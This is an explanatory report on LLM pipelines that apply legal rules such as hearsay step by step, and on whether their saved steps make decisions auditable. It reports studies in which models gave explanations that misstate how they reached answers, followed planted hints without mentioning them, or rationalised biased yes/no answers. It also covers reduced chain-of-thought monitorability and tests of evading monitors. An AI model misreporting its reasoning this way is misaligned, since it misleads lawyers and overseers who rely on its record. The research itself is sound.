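# Decomposed LLM pipelines for applying legal rules: real or apparent transparency

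## What a decomposed pipeline is and what "transparent" can mean

A decomposed pipeline applies a rule to a set of facts in separate steps and saves each step's output for people to read. In legal versions, a language model usually identifies the people, statements or events that the rule refers to (term identification) and decides which of the rule's conditions hold for them (predicate extraction). Then either the model or an ordinary program combines those findings into a conclusion (rule application). The saved outputs, with the explanations the model wrote for them, form the record. Developers point to this record when they call such systems transparent or auditable, but they use those words for several different properties and for systems that work in quite different ways.

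### A legal rule as a set of conditions

*Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) compares a legal rule to an if/then statement, with a condition that is true or false and a consequence that follows when the condition is true. If a rule forbids parking between 2pm and 4pm, and it is 3pm, parking is forbidden. Many rules have several conditions, which lawyers call elements, joined by "and" or "or".

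Hearsay, a kind of evidence that courts often refuse to admit, is a convenient example. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) gives the definition in the US Federal Rules of Evidence as an "out-of-court statement introduced to prove the truth of the matter asserted", which leaves out the full rule's exclusions. Under this basic definition, there must be a statement, the speaker must have made it outside the present trial or hearing, and a party must be offering it to prove that what it asserts is true.

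That condition about purpose causes most of the difficulty. Two examples show why. Both come from LegalBench, a collection of legal test questions, and appear in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026). In the first, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a party wants to prove that Tom was in town. This is hearsay. In the second, Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a party wants to prove that Arthur knew English. This is not hearsay, because Arthur's words show that he spoke English whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

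Each condition becomes a predicate, something that holds or does not hold of a term, such as "made out of court". In their 2025 paper Sadowski and Chudziak write the whole rule as a formula:

IsHearsay(s, l) ↔ IsStatement(s) ∧ OutOfCourt(s) ∧ ∃a (HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedFor(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruth(s, l))

Here s is the statement, l the issue in dispute and a the factual claim that the statement makes. The sign ∧ means "and", ∃a means "there is some a such that", and ↔ means "exactly when". Once someone has decided whether each of the five predicates holds, working out the left-hand side takes no legal knowledge. If any predicate is false, the statement is not hearsay. The legal work is choosing the predicates and then deciding whether each one holds. Turning a legal text or a set of facts into formulas like this is called formalisation.

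### From expert systems to Chain of Logic

Programs that apply formal rules are older than language models. In a rule-based expert system, people write the rules in a formal language and the program derives what follows from them. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems faithful and transparent because they work on explicit symbols by fixed rules of inference. The difficulty is translating a problem into those symbols. To apply the hearsay rule, for example, a person has to read the facts of the case and enter a finding about why the party offers the statement.

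Language models made it possible to automate that reading. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate a question into formal steps and a solver compute the answer from them. They called this arrangement faithful by construction, but did not claim that the translation itself was transparent. *Logic-LM* divides the work similarly for logic puzzles, and Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly.

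A solver is an ordinary program that computes what follows from logical formulas and gives the same output for the same input. One common kind, the SMT solver, checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the user supplies the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If the solver finds that they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) use a solver called Z3 in this way on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements.

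*Chain of Logic* does not use a solver. It builds on chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is missing, calculates it as 13, adds the three sides and answers 30.

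Servantez and colleagues gave this kind of text a fixed form, inspired by the sequence of issue, rule, application and conclusion that lawyers learn. The prompt contains one worked example from a different rule. The model then labels the rule, facts and issue, splits the rule into elements and writes the logical expression that connects them. It answers a question about each element, puts the answers into the expression and evaluates it. Under one of their rules, a court has personal jurisdiction, or power over a defendant, if the defendant lives in the state, or if he has sufficient contacts with it and the claim arises from those contacts. This rule has the form "A or (B and C)". In one case, Dustin lives in Arizona, repairs computers in Oregon and elsewhere, and had a car crash in Oregon. GPT-3.5 wrote "(false or (true and true))" and concluded that jurisdiction existed. The same model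 reached the opposite answer with ordinary chain of thought.

The method averaged 79.3% accuracy across three rules and four long-superseded models, against 69.4% for chain of thought and 75.4% for asking the question directly. Servantez and colleagues also claim that the written steps make decisions transparent and let a user trace a wrong conclusion to its source. The accuracy figures cannot settle that claim because they measure how often the final answer was right, not whether the model reached it by the steps it wrote.

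### Three designs under one name

*Chain of Logic* uses a single call, so one run of the model produces both the steps and the answer. When the model writes the answer, it can still draw on everything in its prompt and training, including the raw facts, a stray hint or a similar exam question. Any of these can affect the answer without passing through the steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of models trained on artificial problems, defines two extremes. Call the problem e₁, the written reasoning e₂ and the answer e₃. In perfect step-by-step reasoning the model computes e₃ from e₂ alone, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it computes e₃ from e₁ and ignores e₂. Both can produce the same consistent text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text. Sometimes, though, the text does reveal a mismatch between the steps and the answer.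 Servantez and colleagues found that under earlier prompting methods a model could get the elements right and the conclusion wrong.

In a model-concluded design, separate calls identify the terms and extract the predicates, and a final model call draws the conclusion. If that last call receives the facts as well as the predicates, it can decide the case from the facts and ignore the predicates, much as in a single call. If it receives only the predicates, the facts can reach it only through what the earlier steps wrote down, including any explanations, which may convey more of the facts than "true" or "false" alone. What the model learned in training still affects the conclusion without appearing in the record, and so do its mistakes in handling "and" and "or".

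The robotics paper *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) formalises the stricter version. Each stage depends only on the one immediately before it, so the robot's observations can affect its actions only through the stages in between, and a reader can check each link separately as a premise and its conclusion. This requires a strong assumption that every stage passes on everything relevant from the stages before it. A legal pipeline built this way would lose any fact that its predicates could not represent.

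In a solver-concluded design, separate calls produce the predicates and a solver applies the encoded rule to them. The predicates determine the conclusion, so the facts can affect it only through them. Because the extraction calls read the whole case, however, a model may infer an outcome first and fill in the predicates to fit it. Some systems also have a model put the solver's result into ordinary language, as Pan and colleagues do for some of their problems, and the model can misstate it.

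Names do not reliably identify the design a study tested. In 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak compared their solver-based hearsay pipeline with a variant called "SD-Direct", in which one call did all the steps. In 2026, they used the same label for a variant with separate extraction calls and one more model call for the conclusion. A pipeline's output can also mislead. One method that Wang and colleagues tested gives a model the logical formulas and asks it to classify the case as if it had run the solver, so the output can look like a solver's result when no solver has run.

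### Four properties called transparency

People who call a pipeline transparent may mean that they can read its steps. They may also mean that the answer depends on those steps, so that changing a finding changes the answer whenever the rule requires it. Or they may mean that each step accurately describes how the model reached it, or that the steps are legally correct. A system can have the first of these properties and lack the others, as an invented case shows.

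A tenant sues her landlord after a fire. To prove that he had been warned, she offers a text message in which the caretaker told him, "The alarm on the second floor is dead." Under the basic definition, the message is not hearsay, because she offers it to prove that the landlord received a warning, and it proves that whether or not the alarm worked. A pipeline produces a record that anyone can follow: the message is a statement, the caretaker sent it outside court, it asserts that the alarm is dead, and the predicate "offered to prove the truth of what it asserts" is false, because the tenant uses the message to show a warning. The pipeline concludes that the message is not hearsay.

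Suppose first that a single call wrote both the steps and the conclusion, and that the model chose "not hearsay" because of the word "warned", which often appeared with that answer in its training data. The recorded steps then had no effect on the answer. An edit test would reveal this by changing a recorded step while keeping the facts fixed. The tester sets the predicate about purpose to true and has the model write the conclusion again. Under the rule, the conclusion should change to "hearsay", but it stays "not hearsay".

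With a solver at the end, the same edit does change the answer, so the answer depends on the record. But the model may still have marked the predicate false because of the word "warned", and added the sentence about the tenant's purpose because such sentences usually accompany that finding. In a second case, the tenant might offer the message to prove that the alarm was dead, with the facts mentioning a warning only in passing. Such a model would mark the predicate false again and give another sensible reason. The solver would work correctly, but the explanation in the record would still not be the model's actual reason for its finding.

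A pipeline can get the law wrong even when its answer depends on steps that the model reports accurately. For example, the developer's instruction for the purpose predicate might read "true if the statement concerns a matter in dispute". The model follows it, marks the predicate true, and accurately explains that it did so because the parties disagree about the alarm. The solver then returns "hearsay", which is wrong, and it will be wrong in every similar case. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026), which presents a system for commercial contracts, similarly acknowledges that if the model misreads a clause while translating it into code, the error becomes deterministic and repeats in every later transaction until someone corrects it.

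Barez and colleagues set slightly different conditions for a faithful explanation, and readability is not one of them. They require that the steps matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), that the conclusion depends on them (causal dependence), that they disclose all the critical causes (completeness), and that they meet the standards of correct reasoning, including legal ones (soundness). They apply soundness less strictly, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound. In the tenant's case, the word "warned" violates completeness. In Barez and colleagues' own example, someone adds to the triangle question a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model may copy the hint into its working and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from.

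Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the process behind a model's output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. The sentence about the tenant's purpose is plausible however the model arrived at it, but it is faithful only if the model based its answer on that purpose. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, also from a courtroom, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

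Two of their recommendations apply to pipelines. They advise against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people can only report whether it convinces them, and anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also recommend testing claims that a system is "inherently interpretable" as they would test explanations produced after the fact, whatever the system's design. Because they expect no method to be perfectly faithful, they ask for a measure of how faithful explanations are for each task or type of input. A developer might then show that a hearsay pipeline's explanations are reliable on whether a statement was made out of court but unreliable on the statement's purpose.

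## The case that separate steps make the decision auditable

In a 2026 paper, Sadowski and Chudziak argue that letting a solver draw the conclusion puts every act of interpretation where a reader can find it. They reason that language models read ordinary prose well but apply rules inconsistently, so the model should supply only the findings. People write the rule and define its predicates in advance, and the solver, which cannot read prose but applies rules consistently, applies the rule to the findings. They point out that because the solver never varies, any variation in the system's answers must come from the model's extraction steps.

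Part of this argument needs no experiment. When a solver derives the conclusion from the rule and the findings, two lawyers who disagree about the conclusion must disagree about the rule or a particular finding, and they can read both. With a free-form chain of thought, they might agree with every sentence of the reasoning and still see that the answer does not follow.

The hearsay rule joins its five predicates with "and", which further narrows what a lawyer has to check. To overturn a conclusion of "hearsay", the lawyer only has to show that one of them is false. Overturning "not hearsay" requires showing that every predicate the model marked false is true, but often there will be only one.

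Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that the model's reading of the terms and predicates introduces uncertainty, which carries through to the conclusion. They promise that a reviewer can locate the system's mistakes, not that the solver makes the findings correct. To help the reviewer, they require the model to explain each term it identifies and each predicate it decides, and they treat an explanation that fails to justify its finding as a warning sign. They also want legal experts to be able to rewrite a definition as interpretations change, without modifying the software.

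*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) applies the same idea to drunk-driving cases that Korean prosecutors handle without a full trial. The model extracts the facts that affect the sentence and links each one to a passage in the police file. In Lee's example, the finding "High risk to public traffic safety" is linked to a passage reporting that the driver crashed into a median barrier. The solver receives only the findings that a prosecutor has approved, so a prosecutor who thinks that hitting a barrier does not amount to a high risk can reject that finding before the solver calculates a fine. If the approved findings contradict each other, the solver stops and the system sends the conflict back to the prosecutor.

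### Martin's nod

The worked example in the 2025 hearsay paper is a LegalBench item in which the issue is whether Martin punched James. The evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked whether he had.

In the first step, the model identifies three terms. The legal issue, l, is whether Martin punched James. The statement, s, is Martin's smile and nod in reply to the officer. The assertion, a, is that Martin punched James, which the model has to infer from the gesture. The model's explanation for s is that nodding and smiling in response to a question can assert a fact.

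The model then labels each of the five predicates true or false. It classifies s as a statement because Martin responded intentionally to a direct question, and as made out of court because he was at the scene with an officer. It also labels as true that the gesture asserts a, that a party is introducing it to resolve l, and that it serves to prove Martin threw the punch rather than to show his state of mind or discredit him as a witness. The solver puts these labels into the formula. All five predicates hold, so IsHearsay(s, l) holds, and Martin's nod is hearsay under the basic definition.

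Suppose a lawyer objects that Martin smiled out of nerves and did not mean to answer. The record shows her that the model treated the smile as an intentional response, so she can challenge that finding directly, whereas a bare verdict of "hearsay" would leave her guessing how the system had interpreted it. If she persuades the judge, the predicate "is a statement" becomes false and the solver must return "not hearsay", regardless of the findings on the courtroom or the purpose of the evidence.

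A dispute about purpose is harder to trace to a single finding in the record. According to the model's explanation, the predicate IntroducedFor is true when the value of the evidence depends on the truth of what Martin asserted, which is also the test for ProvesTruth. A lawyer who thinks the party has some other purpose in mind would therefore be disputing two overlapping findings.

### Asking for the opposite as well

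Sadowski and Chudziak describe a tendency in language models, which they call confirmation bias, to pick out the predicates that hold and neglect those that do not. In a hearsay pipeline, this bias leads to false alarms because the model too often marks all five conditions as met.

To remedy this, Sadowski and Chudziak added complementary predicates in 2025, which are pairs of opposites. The model has to decide both whether Martin made his statement out of court and whether he made it in court. They expected this to force an explicit choice, but warned that the extra predicates lengthen the prompt and might overwhelm some models.

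The printed solver formula contains only the out-of-court predicate. If the model marked a statement as both in court and out of court, the solver would treat it as out of court and not flag the contradiction, although a person reading the record would see it at once. With the rule as printed, the extra question can therefore improve the result only by making the model answer the original questions better.

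Models do contradict themselves when someone asks a question both ways. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models with plain and negated questions on law, medicine and finance, and with open-ended questions on robotics. The legal questions include LegalBench's hearsay items. In one illustration, about a customer who wants to sue a chain of shops, the model answers "yes" to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Kim and colleagues found that a model could have good average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. Their standard is strict, since each hearsay item had about sixty versions, but the illustration shows the kind of contradiction that a pair of complementary predicates would expose.

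### The 2025 hearsay experiment

Sadowski and Chudziak tested the pipeline on the hearsay task from LegalBench. *LegalBench* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, sorts the test items into five groups. In 14 items, someone speaks while testifying at trial, so the statement is not hearsay. In 19, the evidence is conduct that is not a statement. Another 12 involve hearsay in writing or, as with Martin, by gesture. The task ignores the many exceptions under which courts admit hearsay.

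Sadowski and Chudziak ran six models, all since superseded, under five conditions. One was ordinary chain of thought, and another was few-shot prompting, in which the model saw a few solved examples and then answered directly. Two more used the solver pipeline, one with the basic predicates and the other with the complementary ones added. In the fifth, the model did all the steps in a single call, using the same predicate definitions but no solver.

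They report the results mainly as F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of the items labelled "hearsay" by the system that really are hearsay. Recall is the share of the real hearsay items that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both rates are high. It does not count correct "not hearsay" answers, so it can rank two systems differently from accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are correct.

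OpenAI's o1 produced the best result. Its F1 was 0.929 in the pipeline with complementary predicates, against 0.714 with few-shot prompting and 0.835 with the single call. Of the 94 items, 41 are hearsay and 53 are not, so the published rates can be turned back into cases. (The 2025 paper gives the number of items as 95, but its rates fit 94, the number in the 2026 paper.)

| Condition (o1) | Correct, of 94 | Hearsay missed | False alarms | F1 |
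|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 74 | 16 | 4 | 0.714 |
| Chain of thought | 77 | 13 | 4 | 0.767 |
| Solver pipeline, basic predicates | 73 | 3 | 18 | 0.784 |
| Solver pipeline, complementary predicates | 88 | 2 | 4 | 0.929 |
| Single call, no solver | 79 | 3 | 12 | 0.835 |

The basic pipeline got one fewer item right than few-shot prompting. It found nearly all the hearsay but also raised 18 false alarms, the bias Sadowski and Chudziak had described. Complementary predicates cut the false alarms to four and raised correct answers from 73 to 88. Both versions used a solver, and the printed formula does not contain the added predicate, so the 15 extra correct answers seem to have come from better findings by the model.

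Sadowski and Chudziak credit the separate steps and the solver with an improvement of "11.2 percentage points" over the single call. The difference between 0.929 and 0.835 is 9.4 points, or nine cases; 11.2 matches the relative gain, which is 9.4 points as a percentage of the lower score. The pipeline also differs from the single call both in using a solver and in splitting the work between calls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. With only the basic predicates, the single call had a higher F1 than the pipeline for five of the six models.

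The paper also reports a large gain in F1 for o3-mini, from 0.740 with few-shot prompting to 0.867 in the pipeline with complementary predicates. The second figure cannot be right, because the precision and recall printed beside it, 0.821 and 0.780, give an F1 of 0.80. o3-mini decided 75 cases correctly with few-shot prompting and 78 in the pipeline.

The pipeline with complementary predicates did worse than few-shot prompting on the four models outside OpenAI's o-family. F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.657 with GPT-4o mini, from 0.734 to 0.699 with Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.744 to 0.697 with DeepSeek V3, and from 0.782 to 0.701 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the pipeline, Claude found all 41 hearsay items but also labelled 35 of the other 53 as hearsay. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that models with weaker multi-step reasoning cannot handle the extra predicates, but add that the causes remain opaque in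 closed systems. They advise running a pilot before using the method.

The 2025 evidence for higher accuracy therefore comes largely from one model in one of the two pipeline conditions. The argument about locating disputes does not depend on higher accuracy, but a reviewer would have little use for a record that leads to wrong conclusions much more often than a direct answer does.

### Eleven models and three domains

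In 2026 Sadowski and Chudziak repeated the test with eleven newer models and added two tasks from outside law. They also switched the formal language to OWL, a web standard, and wrote the definitions as an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A program called Pellet replaced the solver for applying the rules.

The system stores each finding as an entry, so standard tools can search the record. In one example, a query lists every statement that the model classified as out of court, with phrases such as "told his brother that". An auditor could use such a list to check whether the model had treated similar facts alike across many cases, which would be slow with free-form explanations.

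In one of the new tasks, the model decides whether a scientific abstract describes a method being used for a certain purpose or merely mentions the two together. In the other, it decides whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Sadowski and Chudziak chose tasks in which a rule fully settles the answer and the model can read the predicates from the text. They warn against using the method on other kinds of tasks, after it failed badly at diagnosing respiratory infections. Each task had 94 items.

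The 2026 study also isolated the solver's effect better. It compared the full pipeline with a model-concluded pipeline, which was identical except that a model call replaced the solver at the last step. The table gives average F1 scores, in per cent, with the basic predicates.

| Task | Few-shot prompting | Chain of thought | Pipeline, solver concludes | Pipeline, model concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
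| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Method and purpose | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| Clinical trials | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| All three | 75.2 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 70.1 |

Across all the tasks, the solver pipeline scored 4.6 points higher than few-shot prompting. Sadowski and Chudziak report a p-value of 0.007, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. However, their test treats the 33 combinations of model and task as independent, even though all eleven models answered the same 94 items in each task. When each task was considered separately, only the method-and-purpose task showed a statistically significant gain.

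Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.0%, a much smaller gain than in F1. The pipeline found more of the positive cases (recall rose from 69.0% to 84.7%) but also produced more false alarms (precision fell from 85.3% to 79.4%). Sadowski and Chudziak think this suits screening work, in which missing a case is worse than sending a doubtful one to a person. A court ruling on evidence may not prefer false alarms to missed cases.

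When a model drew the conclusion instead of the solver, the average fell by 9.7 points, to below the level of few-shot prompting. Sadowski and Chudziak infer that splitting a task creates more places for errors and is worthwhile only when a program applies the rule at the end. Most of the drop came from clinical trials, where a single predicate already represents whether the claim follows from the criteria.

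On hearsay, the only legal task, the solver added an average of 0.7 points. It improved the scores of only four of the eleven models, and the average depends heavily on DeepSeek v3.2, which scored 77.6 with the solver and 48.1 without it. The other ten models averaged 75.8 with the solver and 78.0 when they drew the conclusion themselves. Chain of thought also did slightly better than the solver pipeline. Sadowski and Chudziak explain that the difficulty in hearsay cases lies in interpreting the facts, and that a solver cannot correct a wrong finding.

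A near tie in accuracy on hearsay does not defeat the case for auditing, because a court or agency could still prefer the solver pipeline for its guarantee that the conclusion follows from the recorded findings. But that guarantee covers the easiest part of the task, and the model still makes the difficult finding about purpose.

Complementary predicates, which had been decisive for o1, now lowered the average score by 5.0 points across the three tasks and by 2.8 points on hearsay. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that only certain models benefited and that newer ones may be less prone to confirmation bias. They now recommend using as few predicates as the rule allows. None of the eleven newer models matched o1's hearsay score of 0.929 in any of the six conditions. The highest score among them was 0.897, from GPT-5.2 with complementary predicates and no solver.

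Three anonymous reviewers for the *Semantic Web* journal asked Sadowski and Chudziak for major revisions in April and May 2026. One pointed out that with so few items, a small change in predictions can shift F1 substantially, and asked whether the definitions had been designed with knowledge of the test data. The question about the definitions matters for auditing as well as accuracy, because the case for auditability depends on someone with legal authority having settled the rule and its predicates. In 2025 computer scientists wrote the definitions, and in 2026 the two researchers again built the ontologies themselves. In their first abstract, they called these specifications "expert-authored". In the abstract of the revised version, which the journal lists as under review, they say they derive them from "authoritative rule sources".

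### Sentencing and tax

*Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper by Shen, Liu and colleagues, describes a Chinese system for sentencing traffic offences in which legal experts wrote the rules. The experts reduced the law on causing a serious traffic accident to 19 elements, such as the number of deaths, the driver's share of responsibility and whether the driver fled. A language model checks which elements appear in the case description. A fixed logical graph then assigns the case to one of three sentencing ranges: under three years in prison, three to seven years, or more than seven.

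Many of these elements are easier to check than the purpose of a piece of evidence. For example, a reviewer who doubts that two people died can look in the file. Shen and colleagues phrased the elements so that the model would need no specialised legal knowledge, which leaves most of the legal judgement with the experts who drew the graph.

With GPT-4o, the system chose the right sentencing range in 92.2% of 3,000 published judgments. Without the pipeline, GPT-4o scored 65.2% from the facts alone and 81.4% when it also received the relevant law. These figures somewhat overstate how well the system performs, because 2,468 of the sentences were under three years and a program that always chose that range would have scored 82.3%. With DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline had almost no advantage. The model scored 92.17% in the pipeline and 92.13% when it simply received the law, a difference of one case.

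A system for US tax law gives the model a larger role. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) had several model-based agents turn the statute itself into formal concepts and rules, and then into a program that calculates the tax. Other agents checked the rules for consistency and revised them until the system solved all the training cases. Models without special training in reasoning averaged 76.4% accuracy with this system, against 18.8% when they answered directly.

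Sadowski and Chudziak again emphasise "explicit inspection points", at which a legal expert can verify the concepts, the rules and each inference. The expert has more to verify here than in the hearsay pipeline, because a model wrote the rules as well as the findings. But the system reuses the same rules for every taxpayer, so an expert would need to check them only once.

### What the hearsay experiments measured

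Both hearsay papers base their case for explainability on the pipeline's design. In 2025, Sadowski and Chudziak wrote that separate steps offer "inherent advantages for explainability regardless of performance outcomes", and in 2026 they wrote that a practitioner who sees a wrong answer can inspect the record to find the step that failed. Their experiments instead measured how often the final label was correct. Neither study included an edit test or any other test of whether the model's explanations were faithful, or had lawyers look for errors in the records.

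They also did not score the individual findings. The 2025 paper states that comparing the final answers with LegalBench's labels captures any mistake in the terms or predicates, but some mistakes leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a witness makes a statement while testifying, and a party offers it for its truth. The statement is not hearsay, because she made it in court. If the model wrongly finds that she made it out of court and that the party is not offering it for its truth, the solver still returns "not hearsay". The item counts as correct, although both findings are wrong and would mislead an auditor who relied on the record.

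LegalBench's item groups would allow a partial check of whether the pipeline reached "not hearsay" for the right reason. The out-of-court predicate should be false in the 14 items about testimony at trial, and the statement predicate should be false in the 19 items about conduct that is not a statement. Counting how often the model marked these predicates correctly would cover 33 of the 53 items that are not hearsay. Neither paper reports that count.

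Even good scores on such items might not carry over to real files, where the facts are often incomplete or inconsistent. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) found that models that calculated tax accurately from clean facts usually gave the same answer after a contradiction was added, without flagging a problem.

The pipeline in Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 paper did worse than few-shot prompting for some models and tasks. One of the journal's reviewers objected that they had not analysed any of these failures, although they presented the ability to inspect the steps as an advantage. The reviewer asked for at least one example in which the record of the steps helped to diagnose an error.

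## The case that written steps can misreport how the answer was reached

In the hearsay pipeline, the model explains every finding, and a lawyer who reads the explanation will usually take it for the model's reason. Barez and colleagues object to that inference. A model generates its explanation piece by piece, as it generates its answer, and nothing in the process forces the explanation to describe the computation behind the answer. They therefore hold that a chain of thought cannot serve as an explanation unless someone has tested it separately, although they still recommend it for communication and monitoring.

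### Why the text and the computation can differ

Barez and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fact that a chain of thought gives one step after another, whereas the network handles many things in parallel. A model finding the square root of 144 may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a calculation and match the question to similar ones from its training. The written steps usually describe only one of these processes.

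Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined something like a lookup table, for numbers of about that size, with a separate calculation, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues concede that most of the evidence about internal computation comes from smaller models.

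The model in the tenant's case would have misreported its reasons in the same way, since it reacted to the word "warned" and then wrote about her purpose. A lawyer could still use its explanation to check the verdict.

Many researchers nevertheless treat the written steps as a report of how the model computed its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on that assumption for a method or a safety argument. Three of the 13 papers in law and finance did so, but that sample is too small to establish a rate. Their legal examples include a method that breaks legal content into logical expressions, as *Chain of Logic* does.

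### Planted hints

The experimental evidence dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues hid cues in multiple-choice tests. They reordered the options in a prompt's solved examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, and when it was wrong they still wrote detailed arguments for it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

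In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They put an answer into the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and the models usually chose it, often when they would otherwise have answered differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also report a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. The training seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two tests, so neither figure is a general rate of honesty.

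Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what these tests measure. In their version, they first record the model's ordinary answer. They then add a hint to the prompt, a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option. Other researchers call the explanation unfaithful if it leaves the professor out. Zaman and Srivastava reply that it may only be incomplete, because the hint can change the model's written reasoning, which can then change the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

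Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this path. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When they allowed more computation, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. They argue only that omitting the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, and do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

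An incomplete explanation can still be a serious defect for someone auditing a legal decision. Suppose a clerk has written in the tenant's file that her text message is plainly hearsay, and this note leads the model to misread her purpose in offering the message. The finding about her purpose then does produce the conclusion, whether the model runs in a pipeline or a single call. The auditor can see and contest that finding, but she cannot see that the clerk's note led to it.

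### Ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions. Each pair compares the same two things in opposite directions, so the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

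One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Each argument looks passable alone. In a larger run, the model wrongly answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200.

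Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model did much better on one question than on the other, its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no", and the lean favoured the wrong answer to the question it did worse on. In the 2026 version of the paper, the share of flagged pairs ranges from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. Earlier versions reported higher rates, which fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions. Newer models have since replaced the models at both ends of this range.

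Arcuschin and colleagues have not proved that the models leaned towards an answer before producing an argument for it. A change of wording might make a model recall different facts, and it might then reach a different answer by reasoning from those facts. But they also found pairs in which the model kept the same facts and changed only its argument. For the eight models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, the median share of such cases was 18%.

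This test is closer to a legal pipeline than the planted hints are, because a predicate question is also a yes/no question. Sadowski and Chudziak had noticed that models mark too many hearsay predicates as true. If a model is biased towards "yes" and then writes a reason for its answer, the record will contain a sensible explanation for a finding that the bias produced. The percentages do not transfer to legal pipelines. Arcuschin and colleagues used factual questions, where a wrong answer often needs a false statement to support it, and they warn that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect where several arguments are defensible. Questions about the purpose of a piece of evidence often allow several defensible arguments.

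Arcuschin and colleagues also examined hard competition mathematics and found correct answers with bad reasoning. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers, found it failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. A careful reader could catch this because the text contains no such examination. They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one.

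### Whether newer models report their reasoning better

Most of these tests used models that are now old, and some researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones in the studies by Chua and Evans and by Arcuschin and colleagues. But Barez and colleagues argue that more capable models may write explanations that are more plausible but no more faithful.

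OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, gives some support to their caution. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI's model card, Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only some sign of the misbehaviour in the text, not a full account of the causes.

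OpenAI bases this finding largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra would misreport its reasons when applying a legal rule for a cooperative user. But it does show that developers cannot assume a newer model's written reasoning will be easier to audit.

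### Changing the legal authority

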